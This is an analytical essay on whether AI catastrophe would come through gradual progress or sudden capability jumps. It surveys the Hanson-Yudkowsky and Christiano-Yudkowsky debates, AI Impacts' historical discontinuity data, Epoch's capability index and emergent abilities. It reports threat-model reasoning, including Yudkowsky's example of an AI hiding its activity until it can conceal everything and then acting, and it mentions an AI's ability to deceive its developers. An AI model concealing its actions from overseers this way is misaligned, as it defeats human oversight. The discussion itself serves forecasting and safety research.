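# Gradual progress and sudden jumps as routes to AI catastrophe

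## The two arguments and the terms they use

Researchers who think that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, such as the death of most people or a permanent loss of human control, disagree about how this would happen. Some expect it to follow a long series of ordinary improvements, none of which looks alarming at the time. Others expect one system to far surpass all earlier ones before anyone is ready. The difference matters to governments because they can monitor steady progress and tighten the rules as it continues, but would have to prepare for a sudden jump before there are any visible signs of it.

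Both groups assume that AI will change society profoundly, which many people doubt. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, call the believers "transformationalists" and the doubters "skeptics", and argue that the two differ less over technical facts than over how technological change works in the long run. The debate over gradual progress and sudden jumps is mostly among transformationalists. Skeptics can reject both routes, for instance because they expect progress to stall.

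### What "sudden" can mean

Much of the confusion arises because people use "sudden" to describe three different things. The first is a discontinuity, or jump, which is an advance well above what extrapolating past progress predicted. Researchers measure its size in years of past progress. The second is speed, meaning how steep the trend is. The third is the consequences, which can be abrupt even when the capability behind them grows smoothly.

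A hypothetical example shows the difference between speed and continuity. Suppose that a capability measure (a number that tracks what AI systems can do, such as a benchmark score) stands at 1 today and doubles every three months. It reaches 16 after one year, 256 after two and 4,096 after three. This progress is extremely fast, but it is continuous, because anyone who plotted the first year on a logarithmic scale would see a straight line and could extend it to predict the third year's score. Now suppose that the score in another field doubles only once every two years, and in year three a laboratory announces a system with the score that the trend predicted for year thirteen. Progress in that field is usually slow, but it has jumped ten years ahead of the trend.

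The fast curve also illustrates a threshold effect, in which a small change in capability causes a large change in consequences. Suppose a system needs a score of 1,000 to break into a power grid's control network without human help. Its score rises from 990 to 1,010 in less than three days. Nothing unusual happens to the curve that week, but the grid's operators face a new danger.

*Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) makes the same point using image generation, a real case of fast, continuous progress. In 2014 researchers used generative adversarial networks, a kind of image-making AI, to produce crude black-and-white pictures of faces. By late 2018 the pictures were nearly photographic. Each paper made minor improvements and used more computing power, and no project leapt ahead by a huge margin. The essay adds that continuous progress does not keep rivals equal. Rifles improved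 a little every decade, but the nations that could manufacture them still gained a large advantage over those that could not.

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Writers have called takeoff slow, fast, soft, hard, continuous and discontinuous, often without saying which of the questions above they mean. AI Impacts, a research group, cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scale from *Superintelligence*, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The scale measures only duration, so a two-year takeoff would be "moderate" whether or not it contained a jump.

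### The gradual argument and the jump argument

The gradual argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Each gain in AI capability is small.
2. Gains continue, and some of them may speed up others.
3. No limiting factor stops them below a dangerous level.
4. Safeguards improve more slowly than capability does.
5. So AI reaches a dangerous level without adequate safeguards, and no jump is needed.

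The jump argument is shorter:

1. At some step an AI system lands far above the trend, at a dangerous level.
2. People fitted their safeguards and warning signs to the trend.
3. So the danger arrives before anyone has prepared for it.

Small gains matter to the gradual argument mainly because no single release gives anyone a strong reason to stop. The controversial premises are the third and fourth. A limiting factor is anything that slows or stops a trend before it reaches a dangerous level. Candidates include the difficulty of coordinating many workers, the difficulty of changing one part of a system without disturbing the rest, and the fact that nobody can explain how brain-like systems work.

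Many gradualists draw a hopeful conclusion about safeguards from the same picture of progress, as *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* does. If each system is only slightly better than the last, the systems that monitor it are nearly as capable as it is, and developers can shut down misbehaving systems as they appear. Failures would then look like bad product launches. This reply has force, but it depends on people correcting failures about as quickly as new systems arrive. On the invented curve, a safety rule that took a year to write would be based on systems that scored one-sixteenth as high as the systems it ended up governing.

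The jump argument depends just as heavily on its claim that safeguards are designed around the trend. Safeguards built with a wide margin could survive a jump, just as a dam built for a flood much larger than any on record could survive an unprecedented flood. Some jumps are also harmless, such as a program suddenly playing a board game at a level that the trend put decades away.

The two arguments are compatible, because AI could improve smoothly for years, weaken safeguards along the way, and then jump. They cannot both describe the same step on the same capability measure, but either route alone would be enough for a catastrophe. A good argument against jumps therefore doesn't establish safety, and someone who finds a factor that limits gradual progress still has to ask whether a new method could bypass it.

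Threshold effects don't fit neatly into either argument. In the power-grid example, capability stays on trend throughout, so the case belongs to the gradual argument, even though it would feel like a jump to the operators.

### From Good's explosion to Christiano's test

The idea that machines might speed up their own development is older than this dispute. In 1965 the British mathematician Irving John Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people can, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. Its successors would do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good welcomed the prospect, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

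Later writers separated his idea into a process and a possible result. The process, recursive self-improvement, is AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. The possible result, an intelligence explosion, is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Neither requires a sudden jump, because a machine that falls slightly short of people would presumably come before one that far surpasses them, and its help would already have sped up the research.

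Fisher and Severini trace the theme from a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, through the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In his version, radical change comes through a very continuous process. Each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, the next one takes over, and the series adds up to steady exponential growth.

Yudkowsky objected to that kind of extrapolation in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He imagined minds that run a million times faster than human ones, so that a year of thinking takes them 31 seconds. Their next generation of computer chips need not take a year and a half, because that rate reflected how fast human engineers think. This is a good reason to distrust the trend, but it does not settle whether progress would depart from it in a jump or by accelerating steadily.

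Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already debated this with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Their 2008 debate was published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools improve one another in secret until the company can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built tools to build better tools and publicly demonstrated a computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and did not come to dominate any industry. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need a few key ideas and also "thousands of small insights" that accumulate across a large community of builders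 and users.

Yudkowsky answered with what he called recursivity, which is how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its own further work. He thought this helped to explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. The mouse made engineers more productive without redesigning the engineers themselves. Engelbart is also only one example, and his failure is better evidence about office tools than about software that can do research.

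Ten years later, in *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) defended the gradualist side. He argued that somebody will usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before the full one, and that a slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI would already transform the world. He proposed calling takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. World output now takes roughly 25 years to double. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, so if Christiano is right, the world economy will grow far faster than it does now for some years before the most extreme changes.

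The test is precise, but it measures the speed of the economy. A reply to the LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this with a simple model in which world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output is 1 unit and barely grows, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is also 1, because the total then goes from 2 to 4. In the four years before that, AI output rose from 1/81 to 1 and the total rose from about 1.01 to 2, just short of doubling. A little human growth completes the four-year doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow.

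If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, on an equally smooth curve, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI output is an eighth of human output. Over the preceding four years, total output has grown by only an eighth. This counts as a fast takeoff, even though the model contains no jump.

### The exchange of 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's essay and then argued with him in an online chat. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), is heated in places but is still one of the fullest statements of the disagreement.

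Yudkowsky thought the world economy would most likely keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until AI abruptly killed everyone. He expected regulation and slow adoption to prevent earlier systems, however good, from noticeably raising economic output. Christiano's test would then give the result "fast" partly because of bureaucracy, whether AI capabilities had improved gradually or suddenly.

Yudkowsky's deeper objection was to the inference that nearly the same technology will have nearly the same effect. He argued that chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than a tenth of the impact. He also gave a strategic example, in which an AI has a reason to wait while it can hide only 95 per cent of what it is doing, and a reason to act once it can hide everything. He granted that some part of the process would always look continuous, but added, "The real world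 is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways."

Yudkowsky also drew on feedback, comparing self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor. A reactor's multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off. If 1,000 neutrons multiply for 10,000 generations, they will almost certainly die out at a factor of 0.999 but grow to about 22 million at 1.001. Yudkowsky thought that self-improving AI could cross the equivalent threshold almost at once. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubts the comparison because AI research has no equivalent of neutrons being lost, so a system that can improve itself at all is already above the threshold in some sense.

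Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas companies will push AI towards whatever is useful, so large untapped abilities should be rarer. On feedback, he argued that AI's contribution to research should overtake the human contribution when the two are about equally fast. Progress at that point is still at a human pace, with doublings that take about a year. He could imagine AI doubling the speed of all AI research, doubling it again after six months, and again after three. If the intervals kept halving, infinitely many doublings would fit within twelve months, which most people would call an explosion, although Christiano was arguing for the gradual view.

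The disagreement was partly about whether AI capability can jump and partly about whether its consequences can, and the participants in the chat did not always separate the two questions. Yudkowsky's concealment example requires only that consequences change suddenly when gradually growing capability crosses a threshold. His chimpanzee example is meant to show that capability itself can jump.

### Who holds which view today

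Few of the people involved fit either position exactly. Christiano is the best-known advocate of continuous takeoff, yet *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Yudkowsky is the most prominent defender of the sudden jump. Hanson expected a gradual transition that would begin with computer copies of human brains, and his version has become less relevant as machine learning has advanced faster than brain copying. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Christiano's slow-takeoff condition a 69 per cent chance of holding, about four points lower than before the 2021 exchange.

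People have been slow to change their minds in response to evidence, partly because the world would look much the same under both views until the jump. Christiano and Yudkowsky needed another three months to find a question to bet on, which was whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by a set date. Their probabilities differed only modestly, and the Astral Codex Ten essay left open how the result would bear on takeoff.

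In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe the speed of capability gain as one of the main points on which experts still disagree. They find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. They recommend monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends. Above all, they recommend tracking how much AI systems are speeding up AI research, which they consider the most relevant early sign of rapid gains and possible jumps.

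## How often technologies jump, and whether AI is an exception

The strength of the argument for a jump in AI depends partly on how often earlier technologies have jumped. Anyone who expects AI to depart from the usual pattern, whether that pattern is jumps or smooth progress, needs to explain why AI would be different.

The best available count of sudden jumps comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers extended until 2020. It covers subjects including bridges, books, chess programs and deaths from syphilis.

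### How AI Impacts measures a jump

The researchers choose a technology and a number that tracks it, then collect the best value on record at each date. They decide whether past progress looks linear or exponential, and how far back the current trend goes. The yearly rate is the average gain between the first and last points of that stretch. For each new record they calculate:

jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly gain − years since the last value

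Suppose that the record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and that a new device now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five years have passed, so the device is 95 years ahead of the trend. For an exponential trend, the formula uses the logarithms of the values.

AI Impacts (2019) acknowledges that the subtraction at the end of its method has an odd consequence. If a field makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's progress in a day, the measured jump is zero.

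AI Impacts records every jump of ten years or more and calls those of a hundred years or more "large". It separately judges whether each jump is "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point falls well outside any plausible continuation of it. When the data are patchy or noisy, a new record can be decades ahead of the best-fitting line without being much of a surprise.

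*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps equivalent to at least ten years of progress, 20 of them robust. Fourteen of the robust jumps were large, meaning more than a hundred years of progress. These 14 came from ten events, because one event can cause jumps in several trends. Five more events caused robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. Twelve of the 38 trends (32 per cent) contained at least one large robust jump.

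These counts are harder to turn into a base rate. Large robust jumps occurred only about once per thousand years of each trend, but they made up 1.4 per cent of new data points and contributed about 14 per cent of all the progress in an average trend. The yearly figure is low partly because some trends include long periods when little happened. For someone who expects AI to make a great deal of progress in a short time, the 14 per cent figure is probably more relevant.

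### Nuclear weapons, an Atlantic flight and an oversized ship

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Explosives are usually compared by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same job as one kilogram of the explosive. Over roughly a thousand years, this figure rose from about 0.5 to about 2. For the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, it was about 4,500. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The estimate is still more than 3,000 years if we assume a linear trend or leave out the earliest gunpowder.

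Whether nuclear weapons were a sudden jump in cost-effectiveness depends on the metric. AI Impacts estimates that each extra Nagasaki-type bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars. Spreading the cost of the Manhattan Project over the nine bombs that existed by 1946 raises this to about $111,000. TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The comparison is rough, because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but there is no sign that explosive energy suddenly became cheaper in 1945. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares the cost per death instead. It estimates that the wartime bombs were about as cost-effective as firebombing, even with the Manhattan Project included, and that nuclear weapons were ten times cheaper by 1950. On that measure the change was very fast but took several years.

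Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that this gap between TNT and the bomb is unrelated to Yudkowsky's comparison of self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor.

Ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, and had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years. That year John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across, taking around 16 hours in a modified bomber, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts estimates that the flight put the speed at which a military payload could cross the ocean 351 years ahead of the trend.

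Yet aircraft had been improving incrementally since 1903. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic at that speed, it would have beaten the trend in ships by only about six years, but it had nowhere near the range. Aircraft therefore gained speed for 16 years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, until they could fly the necessary 1,600 miles and all of those gains showed up in the record at once. Grace finds the same pattern in the first intercontinental missile in 1957, and argues that anyone watching the trend in rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted that jump. Through threshold effects like these, steady progress on one measure can produce a jump on another.

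The size of a technological jump can depend heavily on which past trend it is measured against, as Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship *Great Eastern* shows. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long record of the world's largest ships, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships instead. If their size was growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early. But warships were growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. The ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. The curve predicted later ships poorly, since on many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

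People who think AI progress is accelerating face the same difficulty. The steeper the trend they expect, the less any new system will stand out from it, so a system that would count as a jump against a slower trend may not count as one against theirs.

### How far the count applies to AI

AI Impacts compiled its list of about ninety candidates by looking for jumps. The list included suggestions from Facebook and Quora, entries for a cash bounty and abrupt-looking graphs from Google Images. A random sample of technologies would almost certainly contain fewer jumps, so the researchers treat their 32 per cent as a loose upper bound. However, they studied some trends for only short periods and could have missed jumps outside them, which would make the figure too low. Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

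The jumps were also concentrated in one kind of measure. Sixteen of the trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and these contained 73 of the 88 jumps. Another six tracked roughly how well a product did its main job, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day, and these contained only two jumps, neither large. Six trends is a small sample, but if this pattern holds for AI, jumps should be more common in narrow skills than in broad usefulness.

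Only two of the 38 trends concerned AI, and neither contained a ten-year jump. The rating of the best chess program rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out on the graph. The neural network AlexNet transformed image recognition in 2012 even though it was only a few years ahead of earlier entrants in the ImageNet contest, the field's main test. Those entrants had been competing for just two years.

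### Was o1-preview a jump?

A more recent candidate is o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It was one of the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. The research organisation Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which makes it possible to apply AI Impacts' method.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives OpenAI's GPT-4 a score of 125.8 in March 2023 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130.0 in June 2024, a gain of 4.2 points in 1.27 years, or 3.3 points a year. o1-preview scored 135.2 just 0.2 years later. That 5.2-point gain would have taken about 1.6 years at the earlier rate, so o1-preview was 1.4 years ahead of the trend. A later Epoch AI table revises GPT-4 to 126.2 and o1-preview to 135.8, which puts o1-preview 1.7 years ahead.

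A lead of about a year and a half is well short of AI Impacts' ten-year minimum. To qualify on the later table, o1-preview would have needed to score about 161, which no model did until GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026.

The result changes with the baseline, and most alternatives make the lead smaller:

| Past trend up to June 2024 | Points a year | Lead of o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4 (March 2023), later table | 3.0 | 1.7 years |
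| From GPT-4 (March 2023), earlier table | 3.3 | 1.4 years |
| From GPT-3.5 (March 2022), earlier table | 5.0 | 0.8 years |
| Epoch AI's own estimate for the period before April 2024 | about 8 | 0.4 years |
| From DeepMind's Gopher (December 2021), earlier table | 10.3 | 0.3 years |

The fourth row uses a rate from Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, which also warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain, so there is reason to distrust the smallest leads. But the largest leads come from a trend only 15 months long. GPT-4 remained at or near the top for most of that period, and almost any improvement looks like a jump when recent progress has been slow.

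The size of the lead can depend on a single date. The earlier table lists Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 in May 2024. By that date, Gemini would have held the record when o1-preview arrived, and the lead would be less than three months. The later table separates two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and dates the stronger one to 24 September, twelve days after o1-preview, which restores the longer lead.

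The scores are also uncertain. On the later table, the 90 per cent interval for o1-preview runs from 132.2 to 139.3, which gives a lead of between half a year and nearly three years. GPT-4's interval extends to 130.1. If its true score were 129.3, progress up to June 2024 would have been almost flat, and o1-preview would be more than ten years ahead. AI Impacts would probably not call that jump robust, because it depends so heavily on one uncertain point in a short series.

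The historical base rates do little to constrain forecasts about AI, as the same index shows. Epoch AI's later table lists 13 record-setting reasoning models between September 2024 and June 2026. At a rate of one large robust jump per thousand years, the chance of seeing one in that period would be about 0.2 per cent. With a 1.4 per cent chance per data point, it would be about 17 per cent. Neither rate suits AI, because new AI records come about every two months, while many of the historical records stood for years or decades.

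AI Impacts' ten-year minimum may also be the wrong test of danger. On the first section's invented curve, where capability doubles every three months, a system that arrives a year and a half early is 64 times as capable as expected. Developers could find that very hard to handle, but AI Impacts would not record it as a jump.

A lasting change in the speed of progress can also catch people out, and jumps often come with one. Fifteen of AI Impacts' 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. Epoch's index has also risen faster since o1-preview. On the later table, it gained about 26 points in the following 19 months, which would have taken more than eight years at the old rate of 3 points a year. No single record raised it by much more than six points, so someone watching only for jumps would have missed most of the change.

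### The argument from human evolution

A base rate is the right starting point for a technology about which nobody knows anything else. Yudkowsky thinks that people do know something else about intelligence, because evolution has already produced it once. His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Humans are vastly better than chimpanzees at science and technology.
2. The biological difference is modest. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, and the two lineages separated only a few million years ago.
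3. So a modest change in brains led to a vast change in abilities.
4. AI developers are also searching for designs that produce intelligence, and should expect to come across a similar step.

Individual brainpower may not explain why humans build rockets and chimpanzees don't. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work) suggests that humans may owe much of their success to group intelligence, through innovations such as language. People can pass on what they learn, so each generation starts with the discoveries of earlier ones. The timing is consistent with this, since humans had modern-sized brains for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed, and everything from the first cities to spaceflight followed within about ten thousand.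 On this account, brains improved gradually until they could support a culture that accumulates knowledge, and the enormous consequences came later.

That explanation still leaves some support for Yudkowsky's view. Chimpanzees that grow up among people don't master human language, so some change in individual brains must have made such a culture possible. If that change was small, it still had vast effects, although they took a long time to appear.

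Christiano's main objection is to the third step. He argues that evolution was not selecting for science or technology. It favoured animals that survived and reproduced, and AI Impacts doubts that early humans were disproportionately better at this than their relatives. If something had selected apes for human-like success, it could probably have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were human-like but somewhat less capable. The gap between chimpanzees and humans would then be a result of what evolution was not selecting for, and would be weak evidence about how abilities grow when someone is trying to improve them. AI companies are trying to improve their systems' abilities, so they should find the weaker versions first.

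Yudkowsky answers that evolution didn't select humans for science either. It selected for skills such as making stone tools and outwitting rivals, and the resulting brains could also do calculus. A lack of selection for science explains why chimpanzees are bad at it, but not why humans are so good at it. He concludes that some improvements are general and bring abilities that weren't selected for.

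This narrows the disagreement to abilities that appear without anyone seeking them. Christiano's objection works well for abilities that companies measure and pay for, but it is weaker for unsought ones. Abrupt gains on particular benchmarks may be minor examples of such abilities. A company would not deliberately make small improvements to an AI's ability to deceive its developers.

Another version of the evolutionary argument relies on brain size alone. If tripling the size of a brain made such a difference, adding computing power to AI systems might do the same. AI Impacts replies that developers can buy more computing power. If it brought outsized gains, they would already be using enormous amounts by the time their systems approached human ability, leaving no cheap improvement to cause a surprise. A new algorithm could still cause one if it suddenly made extra computing power far more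 valuable.

Another problem with the evolutionary argument is that nobody has a record of early humans' abilities over time, so nobody can say how many years ahead of a trend our species was, or whether it was ahead at all. AI Impacts considers the argument weak but thinks further research could strengthen it. For example, researchers might find a mental ability in which individual humans are radically superior to apes and which evolution was plausibly favouring, even indirectly. Christiano's objection would not apply to such an ability.

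### The argument from a missing insight

The other main reason to expect AI to be an exception is that general intelligence might depend on one idea or very few, and researchers might still lack the decisive one. If nothing works well without that idea, AI will improve modestly until somebody finds it, and the next system will be far above the trend.

Some people think intelligence is simple, since evolution found it relatively quickly. This argument depends on the same facts about human ancestry as the previous one, so it adds little independent support. Others suspect that the mental moves used to play the board game Go would be enough for a large class of intellectual work, given some way to handle different contexts. AI Impacts replies that large jumps have been rare even though people have invented many simple things. Before expecting a jump in AI, it would want evidence that intelligence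 is unusually simple even among inventions, and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

There is some evidence that discoveries in basic science can cause jumps. Nuclear weapons depended on the recent discovery of fission, and high-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance at relatively high temperatures, contradicted what physicists believed was possible. But from a quick look at a list of major discoveries, Grace estimates that there were about 70 of similar importance in the twentieth century. Most probably didn't lead directly to a new capability. Penicillin was on the list, and it caused no jump in any of the measures of syphilis that AI Impacts examined.

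It is also possible that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, is already the decisive idea and that the remaining work is mostly adding hardware and making adjustments. In that case, progress would more likely be gradual. Christiano leaned this way in the 2021 exchange. He did not think GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, lacked some core of generality, and he expected systems like it to improve smoothly until they reached human level. Yudkowsky thought something important was still missing.

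Reasoning models offer a partial test, since they are the nearest thing to a major new idea in AI since that exchange. At the upper end of most baselines, o1-preview was about a year and a half ahead of the trend, which is a noticeable step but far smaller than the jump that came with nuclear weapons. The new method may not explain all of that lead. METR, another research organisation, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong discussion, finds that progress on this measure sped up around February or March 2024, months before o1-preview. Several models without the new method were already on the faster trend. This one modest result can't rule out a large jump from a more powerful idea, but it shows that a new method can change the field without one.

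The argument also requires that partial versions of the idea be nearly useless. Christiano expects somebody to build a slightly worse version first, as section one described. An obvious reply is that some inventions are useless when half-finished. AI Impacts gives the example of half a word processor.

The history of superconductors partly supports each side. Physicists had thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductors that worked above about 30 kelvin, or 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that temperature, which was surprising in theory but not far above the trend. The following year, a related material worked at over 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the previous rate. A worse version came first, as Christiano would predict, but it gave only about a year's warning.

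Christiano objects more broadly that heavily funded fields tend to advance gradually. AI Impacts illustrates one possible reason with a hypothetical about guns. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceeded 500 metres per second, and today's best guns managed only 100, manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach the higher speed. Speed might still jump, but the new gun would cost so much that buyers would see no great jump in value for money. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* adds that people search hard for improvements to the things they care about most, and usually find plenty of small ones. Both explanations fit the contrast between the bomb's power and its cost.

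Yudkowsky replies that a well-funded field can still overlook something important, because money goes to ideas that people already believe in. For example, physicists did not generally think nuclear weapons were possible until a few years before their use. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* dates the change of opinion to about 1939, after which the United States spent the equivalent of roughly 1 per cent of a year's national income on building them. It suggests that the prospect of a huge jump may have attracted the money. If so, the history of explosives before 1939 can't show how a field behaves when it is already well funded.

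Grace lists the effect of funding as a question her data might answer but that she had not checked. Until someone does, Christiano's claim is a plausible generalisation with some support from the kinds of measure that jumped. It applies more strongly to AI than it would have to explosives in 1938, because companies already believe that general intelligence is possible and are spending heavily to build it. But most of that money goes to one family of methods, so it offers less protection against a jump caused by an idea from outside that family.

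## Steady improvement and abrupt skills in AI models

Most of the jumps AI Impacts found were in single features of products, and very few were in broad usefulness. Language models may follow the same pattern. Their average error has fallen smoothly for years, but some skills have gone from absent to reliable within a few releases. If dangerous skills arrive that way, the average error gives little warning of them. However, some of the suddenness may come from how researchers score the skills.

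### Why the average error falls smoothly

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all the tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one-half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect model would have a loss of zero.

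Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022, found that loss falls in a regular way as developers add computing power, data and model size. These regularities are called scaling laws. A simplified version for computing power is:

loss = a ÷ (computing power)^b

Researchers estimate the constants a and b from the data. If b were 0.05, every tenfold increase in computing power would cut the loss by about 11 per cent, whether the model was small or large.

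In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) uses this smoothness to argue against an intelligence explosion. He points out that the power laws hold over more than a millionfold range and show no sudden transition. However, he calculated the loss curve in his main chart by putting the growth of computing power into a scaling law, rather than measuring it, so it would look smooth however the models had actually performed.

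More generally, a smooth fall in loss doesn't imply that skills improve smoothly. Suppose a skill affects one token in every 100,000, and the model's loss on those tokens drops overnight from 10 to zero. The average loss falls by 0.0001, which nobody would notice on a chart.

### Emergent abilities and the objection about scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper concludes that extrapolating from smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities. If so, developers could predict a larger model's loss and still be surprised by what it can do.

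Much of the early evidence came from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two indicators the BIG-Bench team proposed. "Linearity" measures how steadily a score rises with model size, and "breakthroughness" measures how much of the improvement appears only in the largest models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the way tests are scored creates most of these jumps. Many tests give a mark only if the whole answer is correct, so a model that gets nine digits of a ten-digit answer right scores the same as one that gets none right. When the researchers gave credit for partly correct answers, improvement usually looked smooth.

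The arithmetic behind their objection is simple. If a task has 100 steps, one error ruins it and errors are independent, the chance of success is the reliability per step multiplied by itself 100 times. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time succeeds on 37 per cent of tasks. At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds on 90 per cent. The table shows what happens if the error rate halves with every new model:

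| Error rate per step | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 8% | 0.02% |
| 4% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 61% |
| 0.25% | 78% |
| 0.125% | 88% |

The left-hand column improves at a constant rate. Someone who saw only the right-hand column would think that the first two models were useless and that the ability appeared with the third or fourth.

The usual reply is that many real tasks are also all-or-nothing. A proof with one false step is invalid, and an intruder who gets past four of a network's five defences has not broken in. For these tasks the harsh score measures what people care about, and partial credit would hide it. Schaeffer and colleagues can accept this and still be right about forecasting. Anyone who had tracked the error rate per step and knew roughly how many steps the task had could have predicted the later rows of the table.

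Multiplying success rates across steps also cannot explain every sudden change. For success on a task to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, the expected number of errors per attempt has to fall from about 2.3 to 0.1, which takes four or five halvings of the error rate. This holds for any long task, whether it has 100 steps or 10,000. If error rates halved every year, the rise would take more than four years. A much faster rise would require either very fast improvement per step or some other cause.

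One possible cause of a sudden jump is the ability to recover from mistakes. If a model with a 1 per cent error rate per step learned to notice and repair nine out of ten of its own errors, its success rate on 100-step tasks would rise from 37 to 90 per cent in a single release. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found signs of this kind of improvement when it compared failed attempts by an early version of GPT-4 with those of a later model. The earlier model tended to repeat the action that had failed, and the later one was much better at adapting to its mistakes.

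### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Some abrupt gains remain when researchers use a smoother score. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted test results against loss instead of model size. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, then began to improve. The threshold remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing marks with continuous ones.

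Loss is predictable, which makes a sudden jump in skill easier to anticipate in one respect. But developers can't locate the threshold for a skill until they have seen a model cross it, which is too late to anticipate the jump in that first model.

Chance also affects whether a model gains a skill. Each training run starts from random numbers determined by a "seed". *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that, on some tasks, models of the same size trained with different seeds split into a group that had the skill and a group that largely lacked it. The share of models with the skill rose gradually as model size increased. A company that trains only one very large model sees only one outcome, so a gradual change in the odds can look like a jump.

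The most dramatic cases come from very small models. In 2022 Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on simple arithmetic puzzles. Some of them memorised the training examples, failed on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly began to solve those too, which the researchers called "grokking". Nanda and colleagues (2023) analysed a network that had learned a form of addition in this way and found that its method for adding had been forming gradually well before its test score improved.

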